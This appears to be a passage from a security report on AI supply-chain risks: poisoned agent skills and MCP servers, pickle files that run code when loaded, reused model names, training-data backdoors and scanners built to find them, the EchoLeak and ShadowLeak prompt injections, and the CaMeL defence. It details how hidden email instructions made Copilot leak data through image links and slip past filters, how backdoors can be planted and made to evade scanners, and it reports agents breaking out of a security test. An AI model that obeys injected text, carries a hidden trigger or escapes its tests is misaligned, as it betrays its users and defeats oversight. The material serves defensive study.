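On 5 June 2026 an attacker added files to the durabletask repository on GitHub, using the same contributor's account as in the May attack on that project. According to StepSecurity (2026), these were configuration files that made certain AI coding tools and editors run code as soon as a developer opened the folder. The developer did not have to install a package or ask the agent to do anything. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories later that day.

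### How common malicious servers and skills are

Researchers have scanned public collections of MCP servers and skills to find out how many are dangerous. Their results vary widely, mainly because they count different things. A vulnerable tool has a weakness that someone else could exploit, perhaps because its author was careless, while a malicious tool is meant to cause harm.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers with a general code scanner and a scanner designed for MCP. They found ordinary security weaknesses in 7.2% of the servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 100 servers. The second figure probably includes some false alarms, because developers of legitimate tools also give the model instructions, such as "always call this tool before editing a file", which a scanner can mistake for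 an attack. The MCP scanner could also have missed the attack in postmark-mcp, because the package's harmful line was in the code and not in a description.

Two studies from early 2026 looked at agent skills. One of them, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, using a code scanner and a language model that judged the text. It found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills, and severe patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2%, or about 1,600 skills.

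In the test sample, the study's method was right 86.7% of the time when it flagged a skill as vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the skills that really were vulnerable. Removing the false alarms lowers the share of vulnerable skills from 26.1% to 22.6%, and adding the missed cases raises it to about 27%, close to the original figure. This correction assumes that the method was as accurate on the whole collection as on the test sample. It doesn't apply to the 5.2% figure for apparent malice, which could be much less accurate.

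Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, used a stricter test, counting a skill as malicious only after confirming its harmful behaviour. They found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two community registries, or 0.16%, compared with 5.2% in the earlier study.

The lower figure, 0.16%, is the better estimate of how many skills were deliberately harmful, because a suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation. A backup skill, for instance, has to copy files to another computer. But 0.16% is a minimum, because the count would miss a skill that is harmless when tested and attacks later, as postmark-mcp did.

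The 157 malicious skills fell into two groups. Some used code to steal credentials, as malicious packages do, while others used written instructions to manipulate the agent's decisions. One person or group was responsible for 54.1% of them, about 85 skills, which imitated well-known brands using a common template. A single attacker arriving or leaving can therefore quickly change the share of skills that are malicious. The registries removed 93.6% of the malicious skills within 30 days of the researchers' report.

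Such a low share makes automatic screening difficult. Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills, of which 16 are malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 114 alerts, of which only 14 would be real. Someone would have to review about eight alerts for each malicious skill found, and the scanner would miss the other two malicious skills.

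### Which defences would have worked

Security companies and package registries recommend several defences against tampered packages. They would have had quite different effects on the two attacks:

| Defence | Agent Framework | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Protects existing users | Protects existing users |
| Waiting period before updates | One day is enough | Seven days may be too short |
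| Short-lived publishing credentials | Helps if the attacker used a stolen token | No effect |
| Comparing the release with its source | Reveals the added code | Reveals it only in a comparison with Postmark's own code |
| Registry of approved packages | Little effect if new versions pass automatically | Blocks it if a reviewer checks who published it |
| Sandbox | Could block most of the theft | Little effect |

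#### Pinned versions

A developer who pins a package tells the installer to use one exact version, so a new release has no effect until somebody changes the pinned version. Anyone who had pinned agent-framework to 1.26.0, or postmark-mcp to one of its harmless versions, would have been safe. A lockfile does the same for all the other packages a program depends on. In April 2026, after an attack on a different package, Microsoft (2026) advised customers to use both pinning and lockfiles. It repeated the advice to pin when its own package was attacked.

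Many users let the installer choose the newest release of a package. PyPI calculated that about 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs during the attack of March 2026 were of a tampered version, installed by users who had done this.

Pinning also delays security fixes. A company still has to update eventually, and a pin does not help it decide whether the new version is safe. Pinning also does not protect a developer who first installs a package while a tampered version is available.

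#### Waiting periods

Some installers can refuse any version published less than a set number of days ago, which gives security companies time to examine it. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reported that the company detected each malicious version within three minutes of publication. A one-day wait would have protected every user of Agent Framework and of the tampered LiteLLM releases.

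postmark-mcp took longer to expose. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious and vulnerable packages, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. A company with a seven-day wait could have installed it on 24 September, unless the author had deleted it by then. A two-week wait would have been enough.

Waiting works best against crude attacks on popular packages, because many companies scan those packages. A more patient attacker could write code that stays inactive for a month. A long wait also leaves known weaknesses unpatched, so companies need a way to install urgent fixes sooner.

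#### Signed and verified publishing

Like LiteLLM, the communications company Telnyx switched to PyPI's short-lived publishing tokens after attackers tampered with its package in March 2026, according to Akamai (2026). The same step could have stopped the attack on Agent Framework if the attacker had a stolen token and the project accepted only short-lived ones. It would have done less against an attacker who controlled an administrator's account and could run or alter the release pipeline, as in LiteLLM's October breach.

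Digital signatures and "verified" badges have a related weakness. As SANS explained, evidence that a publisher's account is legitimate does not show that the publisher meant to release a particular version. A signature on postmark-mcp would have correctly identified its author, but the author was the one stealing data.

#### Comparing the release with its source

Most open-source projects publish both their source code and a finished package. An automated check can rebuild the package from the source and compare the result with the published package. For version 1.26.1 of Agent Framework, the check would have found no matching source, which is reason enough to block an installation. Applying the same method to the copy a developer receives would have exposed the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's cache.

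For postmark-mcp, the result depends on which source the check uses. Postmark's repository did not contain the harmful line. But an automated check normally follows the link the package's author supplies, and a dishonest author can link to a repository with the same harmful code as the package. The check also fails when an attacker changes the source itself, as happened to durabletask in June.

#### Approved registries

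A company can require its developers to install packages and plugins from an internal registry that holds only approved software. Even a reviewer with no knowledge of programming could have asked Postmark about postmark-mcp, learned that it was not Postmark's, and kept it out of the registry.

Agent Framework would have passed the same review, since it really was Microsoft's. Many internal registries then fetch new versions automatically. They can also prolong an attack by keeping a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it, so Taylor told companies to search their internal copies.

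#### Sandboxes

A sandbox, which limits the files a program can read and the addresses it can contact, could have stopped most of the theft from users of Agent Framework. The malware sent everything to one address at webhook.site and had no fallback, so allowing connections only to approved sites would have blocked it. A company could also have blocked the internal address that issues managed-identity tokens, except for jobs that need it. But build pipelines need some credentials, and a sandbox cannot hide a secret from malware running inside the job that uses it.

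postmark-mcp would have worked inside a strict sandbox. It needed only its Postmark key and a connection to Postmark, and the stolen copies left through that same connection. A company would have needed a control on the email itself, such as a rule that blocks unapproved BCC addresses or an alert when one outside address starts to receive a copy of everything. Koi advised users to search their email logs for the author's domain, which could also show them which messages he had received.

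#### Defences against harmful instructions

Some of these measures also work against harmful instructions. A company can pin a skill's text as it would a program, and an assistant can store a copy of each tool's description and ask for approval again if it changes. This would deal with a server that changes its description after review, but the reviewer would still have to recognise a harmful instruction on first reading.

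A sandbox around the plugin helps less here, because the agent carries out the attack with its other tools. The company has to restrict the agent instead. If an agent that converts currencies has no access to saved passwords, a poisoned description cannot make it reveal them.

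## Downloaded models: harmful code in files and hidden behaviour in weights

An organisation that does not want to send its data to an inference provider can download an open model and run it on its own machines. The model then becomes part of the organisation's software supply chain, much like a package from PyPI. Many open models come from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that users often download a compressed, merged or fine-tuned version instead of the original release. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a task, and anyone can do it and upload the result.

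A downloaded model can cause harm in three ways. Its file may run code on the computer that loads it, an attacker may have taken over the name users know it by, or its weights may contain a hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanners as a first defence against harmful code in model files. These scanners cannot find a behaviour that exists only in the weights, because the weights are just tables of numbers.

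### Files that run code when loaded

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. Some instructions can call Python functions, including ones that start programs. An attacker can add a call that opens a connection to their own server, and it will run as soon as somebody loads the model.

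Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, removes this route. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a short header that gives the name, type and dimensions of each table. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. However, a model's repository may include Python files that define how the model works, and a company that agrees to run those is again trusting the uploader's code.

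Hugging Face checks pickle files with Picklescan. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models that Picklescan had failed to mark as unsafe. Both contained code that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI and found two likely reasons it worked.

One was the compression format. PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, normally packs its files as ZIP, but the attacker had used 7z. This probably kept Picklescan from examining them. It also kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening the files, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

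The pickle files were also broken partway through. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, whereas Python starts running the instructions immediately. ReversingLabs demonstrated the difference with a harmless file that wrote a line of text to the disk and had one faulty byte near the end. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python also stopped with an error, but only after writing the text.

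Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. Picklescan also has a more basic weakness. It checks files against a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions that could run code but were not on the list. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reported that several security firms had found further ways to abuse the format.

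Other scanners also perform poorly. *SafePickle* (2026) tested four existing tools on 727 pickle-based files from Hugging Face, using the F1 score, which is high only if a scanner catches most malicious files and raises few false alarms. The tools scored between 7% and 63%, while SafePickle's own method scored 90%. Its developers had built the dataset, which gave their method an advantage. On files from another research project, the method scored 81%, only five points ahead of that project's method.

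A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by accepting only safetensors files. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the company can convert it in a sandbox with no credentials or network connection.

### Names that change hands

Developers usually identify a Hugging Face model by its author and name. Suppose a start-up called Lingo publishes a model as Lingo/translate, and other companies put that name in their code. If Lingo later deletes its account, an attacker can register "Lingo" and upload a different model under the same name. The other companies' software may then download the attacker's model without a change to their code.

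Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, described this weakness for Unit 42. After a simple deletion, the companies get an error until somebody takes the name, and the error may prompt them to investigate. They get no such warning if Lingo first transfers the model to a new owner, perhaps after a takeover, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the companies get the attacker's model instead.

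Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists. All three offered models from Hugging Face, so customers could receive an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names.

The researchers tested the attack on two of the catalogues by registering abandoned author names and uploading models that connected back to their own server. On Vertex AI, they gained access to a container with limited permissions. On Azure, they gained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They then removed the harmful code.

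Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared, so that customers cannot deploy them. An attacker who registers a missing author's name between two scans might still avoid detection, because the author would appear to exist again. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano considered the wider problem unsolved.

A company can protect itself by pinning the model to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the repository. An attacker can copy the author's name and the model's name, but the new repository won't contain that commit, so the download fails. The company can also copy the model to its own storage, if it checks the copy first.

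### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

A safe file format and a pinned version do not help if the model's original training was compromised. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. This may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because the testers do not know the trigger.

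Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

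The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. The researchers also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

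The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Anthropic said each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared what it wrote next. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the average increase was more than 200 for every size of model by the end of training.

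The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

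An attacker could plausibly publish 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that attackers might be able to manipulate up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that ends up in training data. Anthropic argued that it is harder to make sure a developer collects the poisoned pages.

### Why a more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant

Gibberish is easy to teach a model because almost any random output counts as success. A model that secretly adds a security flaw to a program has to recognise the right occasion, keep the rest of the program working and put the flaw where it has an effect. Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure code, or to bypass a model's safety rules, than to produce gibberish.

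Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive it. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. The largest model in the main experiment was much smaller than the leading commercial models.

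The researchers did test a more harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, teaching an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with dangerous requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would have to get those examples into a developer's fine-tuning data, which is a different task from publishing web pages.

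An attacker who does the fine-tuning can plant much worse behaviour. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that made agents leak data when a request contained certain words. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration, while scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. Someone could upload such a model to a public platform and present it as a useful free assistant.

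In newer work from 2026, cited by Zeng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses web text. They planted backdoors that made agents run commands and that survived later training on clean data. Later training is therefore not a dependable safeguard. However, the figure of 250 documents comes from the gibberish experiment and cannot be assumed to apply to this kind of attack.

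### Searching for backdoors

In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in models when the trigger and behaviour are unknown. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. Some of these outputs may repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

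The scanner then picks out strings that recur in the outputs and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't always have to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour.

Two methods from November 2026 look for changes in the weights instead. Zeng and colleagues, also at Microsoft, showed that someone with access to a model's weights could alter a tiny part of them so that an agent ran a chosen command when it met a trigger. They then had AI agents build a detector for such tampering. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model, along with a description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. The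 small model had a backdoor that made it write code that contacted the wrong web address.

Bulut also tried a simpler check, which ran the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. The methods had these error rates:

| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, backdoors with a fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
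| Zeng and colleagues | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Bulut, summary of weights, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut, summary of weights, adapters | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Bulut, comparison of outputs, full fine-tuning | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Bulut, comparison of outputs, adapters | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that alters a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Developers often share adapters because they are small and take little compute to train, so it is a serious gap that the weight summary failed completely on them. Bulut's method also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the web address.

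These rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers tested different backdoors in different models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested only 13 clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. In a harder test, their scanner found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. At the false-alarm rate Zeng and colleagues measured, a company that scanned 50 clean models would have to investigate about five false alarms.

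All of these researchers knew which models had backdoors and had made most of them, but a real attacker might design a backdoor to avoid the scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested this possibility. Its method recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models. When Khilar trained eight more backdoored models to evade detection by the method, it recovered none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

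Larger models may also be harder to check. Khilar quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Cryptographers have proved that, for some types of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

A company that uses a commercial model through an API cannot run most of these checks, because it doesn't have the weights. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files. The company has to rely on the developer's own tests.

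### What attackers have done so far

The evidence of real attacks is strongest for harmful code in model files. Someone uploaded the two nullifAI models to a public platform, and the code in them would have connected to a real server. But ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than a campaign, partly because they did not imitate a popular model, and it did not identify any victims.

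Saraf and Balassiano found weaknesses in how widely used services handle reused names, but they carried out the takeovers themselves and reported no attacks by anyone else. An attacker would need little skill to do the same, since registering an abandoned name is easy.

The evidence on hidden behaviour comes mainly from experiments. Backdoored models are publicly available on Hugging Face, but the known examples come from researchers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two, both with "backdoor" in their names. In 2023, the company Mithril Security altered a model to repeat one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration. The model still performed normally on standard tests.

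The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because victims are unlikely to notice a working backdoor. Searches of public models have not settled the question either. Bulut cites an audit in which two language models each examined 103 public models. The first flagged two, and the second flagged one and reached no verdict on the other 102.

Cost is unlikely to deter attackers from planting backdoors in models. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that an inexpensive language model planted a selective backdoor in another model in 16.5 minutes, for $1.74. Attackers may still prefer stolen keys and tampered packages, which give immediate access and do not require a victim's agent to encounter the right trigger.

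### What a signature or a bill of materials proves

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* recommends that users check where a model came from instead of relying on its test scores. The paper's altered models scored almost the same as the originals, with an average change of 0.07 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. The recommended checks include a signed record of how the developer built the model and a digest of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

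To sign a model, the developer uses a secret key to create a signature from its digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since someone with the secret key signed it. Signing would stop an attacker who had taken over an abandoned name, as long as users accepted only the original developer's key, because the attacker could only sign the replacement with a different one.

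Signatures also help if an intruder gets into the platform that hosts the models. Zeng and colleagues write that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal security test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An intruder who could replace files there could alter a model without changing its name or author, but a user who checked the developer's signature would notice the change.

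A developer can sign a backdoored model, either unknowingly or on purpose. If 250 poisoned documents in the training data caused the backdoor, the signature would still correctly show that the file came from the developer and that nobody had altered it since.

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model or AI product, such as the base model, datasets, later fine-tuning and software packages. If the supplier signs the list, the customer knows who issued it and that nobody has changed it, but not that it is complete or true. Even a complete list would probably not reveal poisoned data. For example, an entry for a large collection of web pages would look the same with or without the 250 poisoned documents.

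The list is more useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with good records can quickly look up which of its products use that model or a fine-tuned version of it. Checks like Bulut's also require knowing the base model, because the reviewer needs the original weights for comparison.

No signature, list or scan can guarantee that a model will behave well, so Zeng and colleagues also advise companies to apply least privilege to agents, record their commands and network connections, and require approval before agents send data outside the company. Even with these controls, a backdoored model could write a false summary of a document.

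## EchoLeak: an email that gave instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It answers employees' questions using the emails, files and messages they have permission to read. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak some of this material by sending an employee an email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

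EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, so an attacker needed no access to the assistant and only had to write something it would later read.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the employee's material for passages that bear on a question, then adds them to the model's input along with the question. An email from a stranger can be one of those passages. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in this order:

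1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with no malware attached. It contains instructions, worded as a request to the person who receives it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and picks out sensitive details from the material it has retrieved.
4. It writes those details into the web address of an image and includes the image in its answer.
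5. The employee's software tries to display the image. Its request for that address carries the details to the attacker's server.

Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to click on anything. But it works only if the employee asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email, so an attacker would need to write about a subject likely to come up in ordinary work.

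The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A filter for injected instructions in incoming text missed ones that seemed to address a human reader. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link. The third defence limited Copilot's interface to loading images from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web pages on request, so it could pass the data to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

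Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it remotely, with no account and no help from the victim.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders cannot check this, but no victim has come forward.

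Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from an AI product in general use. That overstates what happened, because the only known attack was the researchers' own demonstration. The software developer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, also considered it less novel, describing it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which the victim had to click a link (Willison, 2025).

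Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which affected users who had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, put their contents into a web address and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own computers and network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no sign of real victims.

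### Why an identity check does not stop it

Okta kept out the Drift attackers by checking the IP address they connected from. A similar check, a second factor or a sender-constrained token would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was working for an employee who had logged in properly, and it read only what that employee was allowed to read. Afterwards, the company would have no stolen token to revoke, but it would still have to replace any passwords or keys in the leaked text.

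Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. A program with more access than the person making a request uses that access on the person's behalf. Suppose an office print service can open every file on the network. An employee who cannot open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service prints it because its own access is valid. The usual fix is for the service to check the employee's permissions instead of its own.

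That remedy depends on knowing who made the request. In EchoLeak, the employee asked a question and the attacker supplied further instructions, but both reached the model as text in the same input. Copilot checked the permissions of the employee, who was entitled to see the documents. Copilot had no reliable way to tell that the instruction to put the documents' contents into a web address came from the attacker.

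### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Programmers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. A website might build a database command that includes the text a visitor types into a search box. If the visitor types part of a command, the database may run it and reveal or change its records. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs it.

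The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection could mislead developers into expecting a similar fix. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no separate place for commands. The model predicts the next token from a single sequence that contains the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email. Developers can train a model to give some parts more weight, or mark the email as untrusted, but neither measure guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the email. The same weakness lets a plugin's description misdirect an assistant.

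David C therefore called language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He concluded that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should instead make it less likely and less damaging. A company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model. That month, OpenAI also acknowledged that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

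One reply is that companies can contain prompt injection like other untrusted input, even if they cannot eliminate it. Web browsers run code from unknown websites, but they are reasonably safe because they limit what that code can reach. EchoLeak gives this argument some support, because only one of the three defences that failed had to judge the meaning of the email. The other two were ordinary web controls, and the zero-click attack would have failed if Microsoft had closed the gap in either of them.

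David C largely accepts this. He recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also endorses a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open internal files, because the stranger isn't allowed to open them.

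The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop the assistant from using an internal price list to answer a customer's email. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These options would also block some legitimate uses, but fewer. Containment also requires a company to find every route data can take out. Microsoft had restricted where images could come from, and the attack still got data out through one of Microsoft's own services.

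### How often attacks succeed against current models

Developers train their models to ignore instructions in retrieved material. Some also add probes, which inspect that material before the model acts on it, or classifiers that block dangerous actions. Developers publish the results of testing these defences in documents called system cards.

The most detailed recent figures are in the card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They include results from a test that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The test contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios and is based on public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents leak data, destroy files or send money.

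Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not quite even, because Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers and tested the others as their developers offered them to the public.

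Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was controlling a computer through the screen. In the scenarios where it called tools directly, which are closest to the work of an email assistant, no attack succeeded within 15 attempts.

These attacks were fixed in advance, and a model that resists known attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The rate for the same model was 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios and Anthropic changed some of the test conditions.

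Anthropic also reported tests with stronger attackers. In the coding and screen-control tests, Gray Swan's attack software had been trained on the scenarios it would face. The browser test used attacks that had worked against an older Claude model.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios with a successful attack, no injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
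| Coding | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In the coding test, 56.87% of attempts succeeded without probes and 12.80% succeeded with them. Even with probes, an attacker with 200 tries succeeded in nearly every scenario.

One of Anthropic's other safeguards caused much of this weakness. Fable 5.1 passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests in the coding test. Without probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that chooses a model for its resistance to injection also needs to know which other models may answer in its place.

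Anthropic considers the coding test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers rarely know the exact task and risk detection with each attempt. That is reasonable for a system built inside one company, but an attacker targeting a product as widely sold as Copilot could buy a subscription and practise on it.

Models have quickly become better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a screen, an attacker had a 17.8% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 78.6% chance of having succeeded by the 200th, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards reduced the chance after 200 attempts only to 57.1%. Seven months later, attackers who had 200 attempts per scenario against Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios (14%), although the attackers in the two tests may have differed.

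Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Companies often use cheaper models for bulk work such as sorting email, so those models' resistance to injection matters too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress on this with Claude Haiku 5.5.

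According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, so about 2.9% succeeded. We can't tell whether that is better or worse than Anthropic's results without knowing the number of attempts and the type of attack.

Even a low attack success rate can be too high for a system that reads thousands of messages. Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for attacks on an earlier browser agent and said this "still represents meaningful risk".

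### CaMeL: limiting the damage when a model is deceived

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume that an attacker can deceive any model that reads untrusted text, so CaMeL prevents such a model from deciding what the system does.

Suppose an employee tells an assistant, "Send Sam the report he asked for in his last email." CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

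1. The first model sees the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, which finds Sam's last email, gets the name of the report, opens that file and sends it to Sam.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the name of the report. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything or add a step to the plan.
3. The ordinary program carries out the plan and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks this record against the company's rules.

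If an attacker has hidden instructions in the email, the second model may return the wrong file name, such as that of the salary file. Following its plan, the system would then try to send Sam the salaries. A rule that files may go only to people already allowed to read them would block this or make the system ask the employee first, even though the attack on the second model fully succeeded.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel jobs, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. Some requests, such as "Do whatever Sam asks in his email", are difficult for CaMeL because the plan depends on text that the first model is not allowed to read. This is also the kind of request that an attacker would most like to exploit.

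A company must also write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, employees will get frequent approval requests and may start to accept them without reading. CaMeL protects only the actions it checks. EchoLeak's data left when the employee's software displayed an answer, so CaMeL would have stopped the leak only if its rules also covered external images in answers.

### One success in 1,000 attempts

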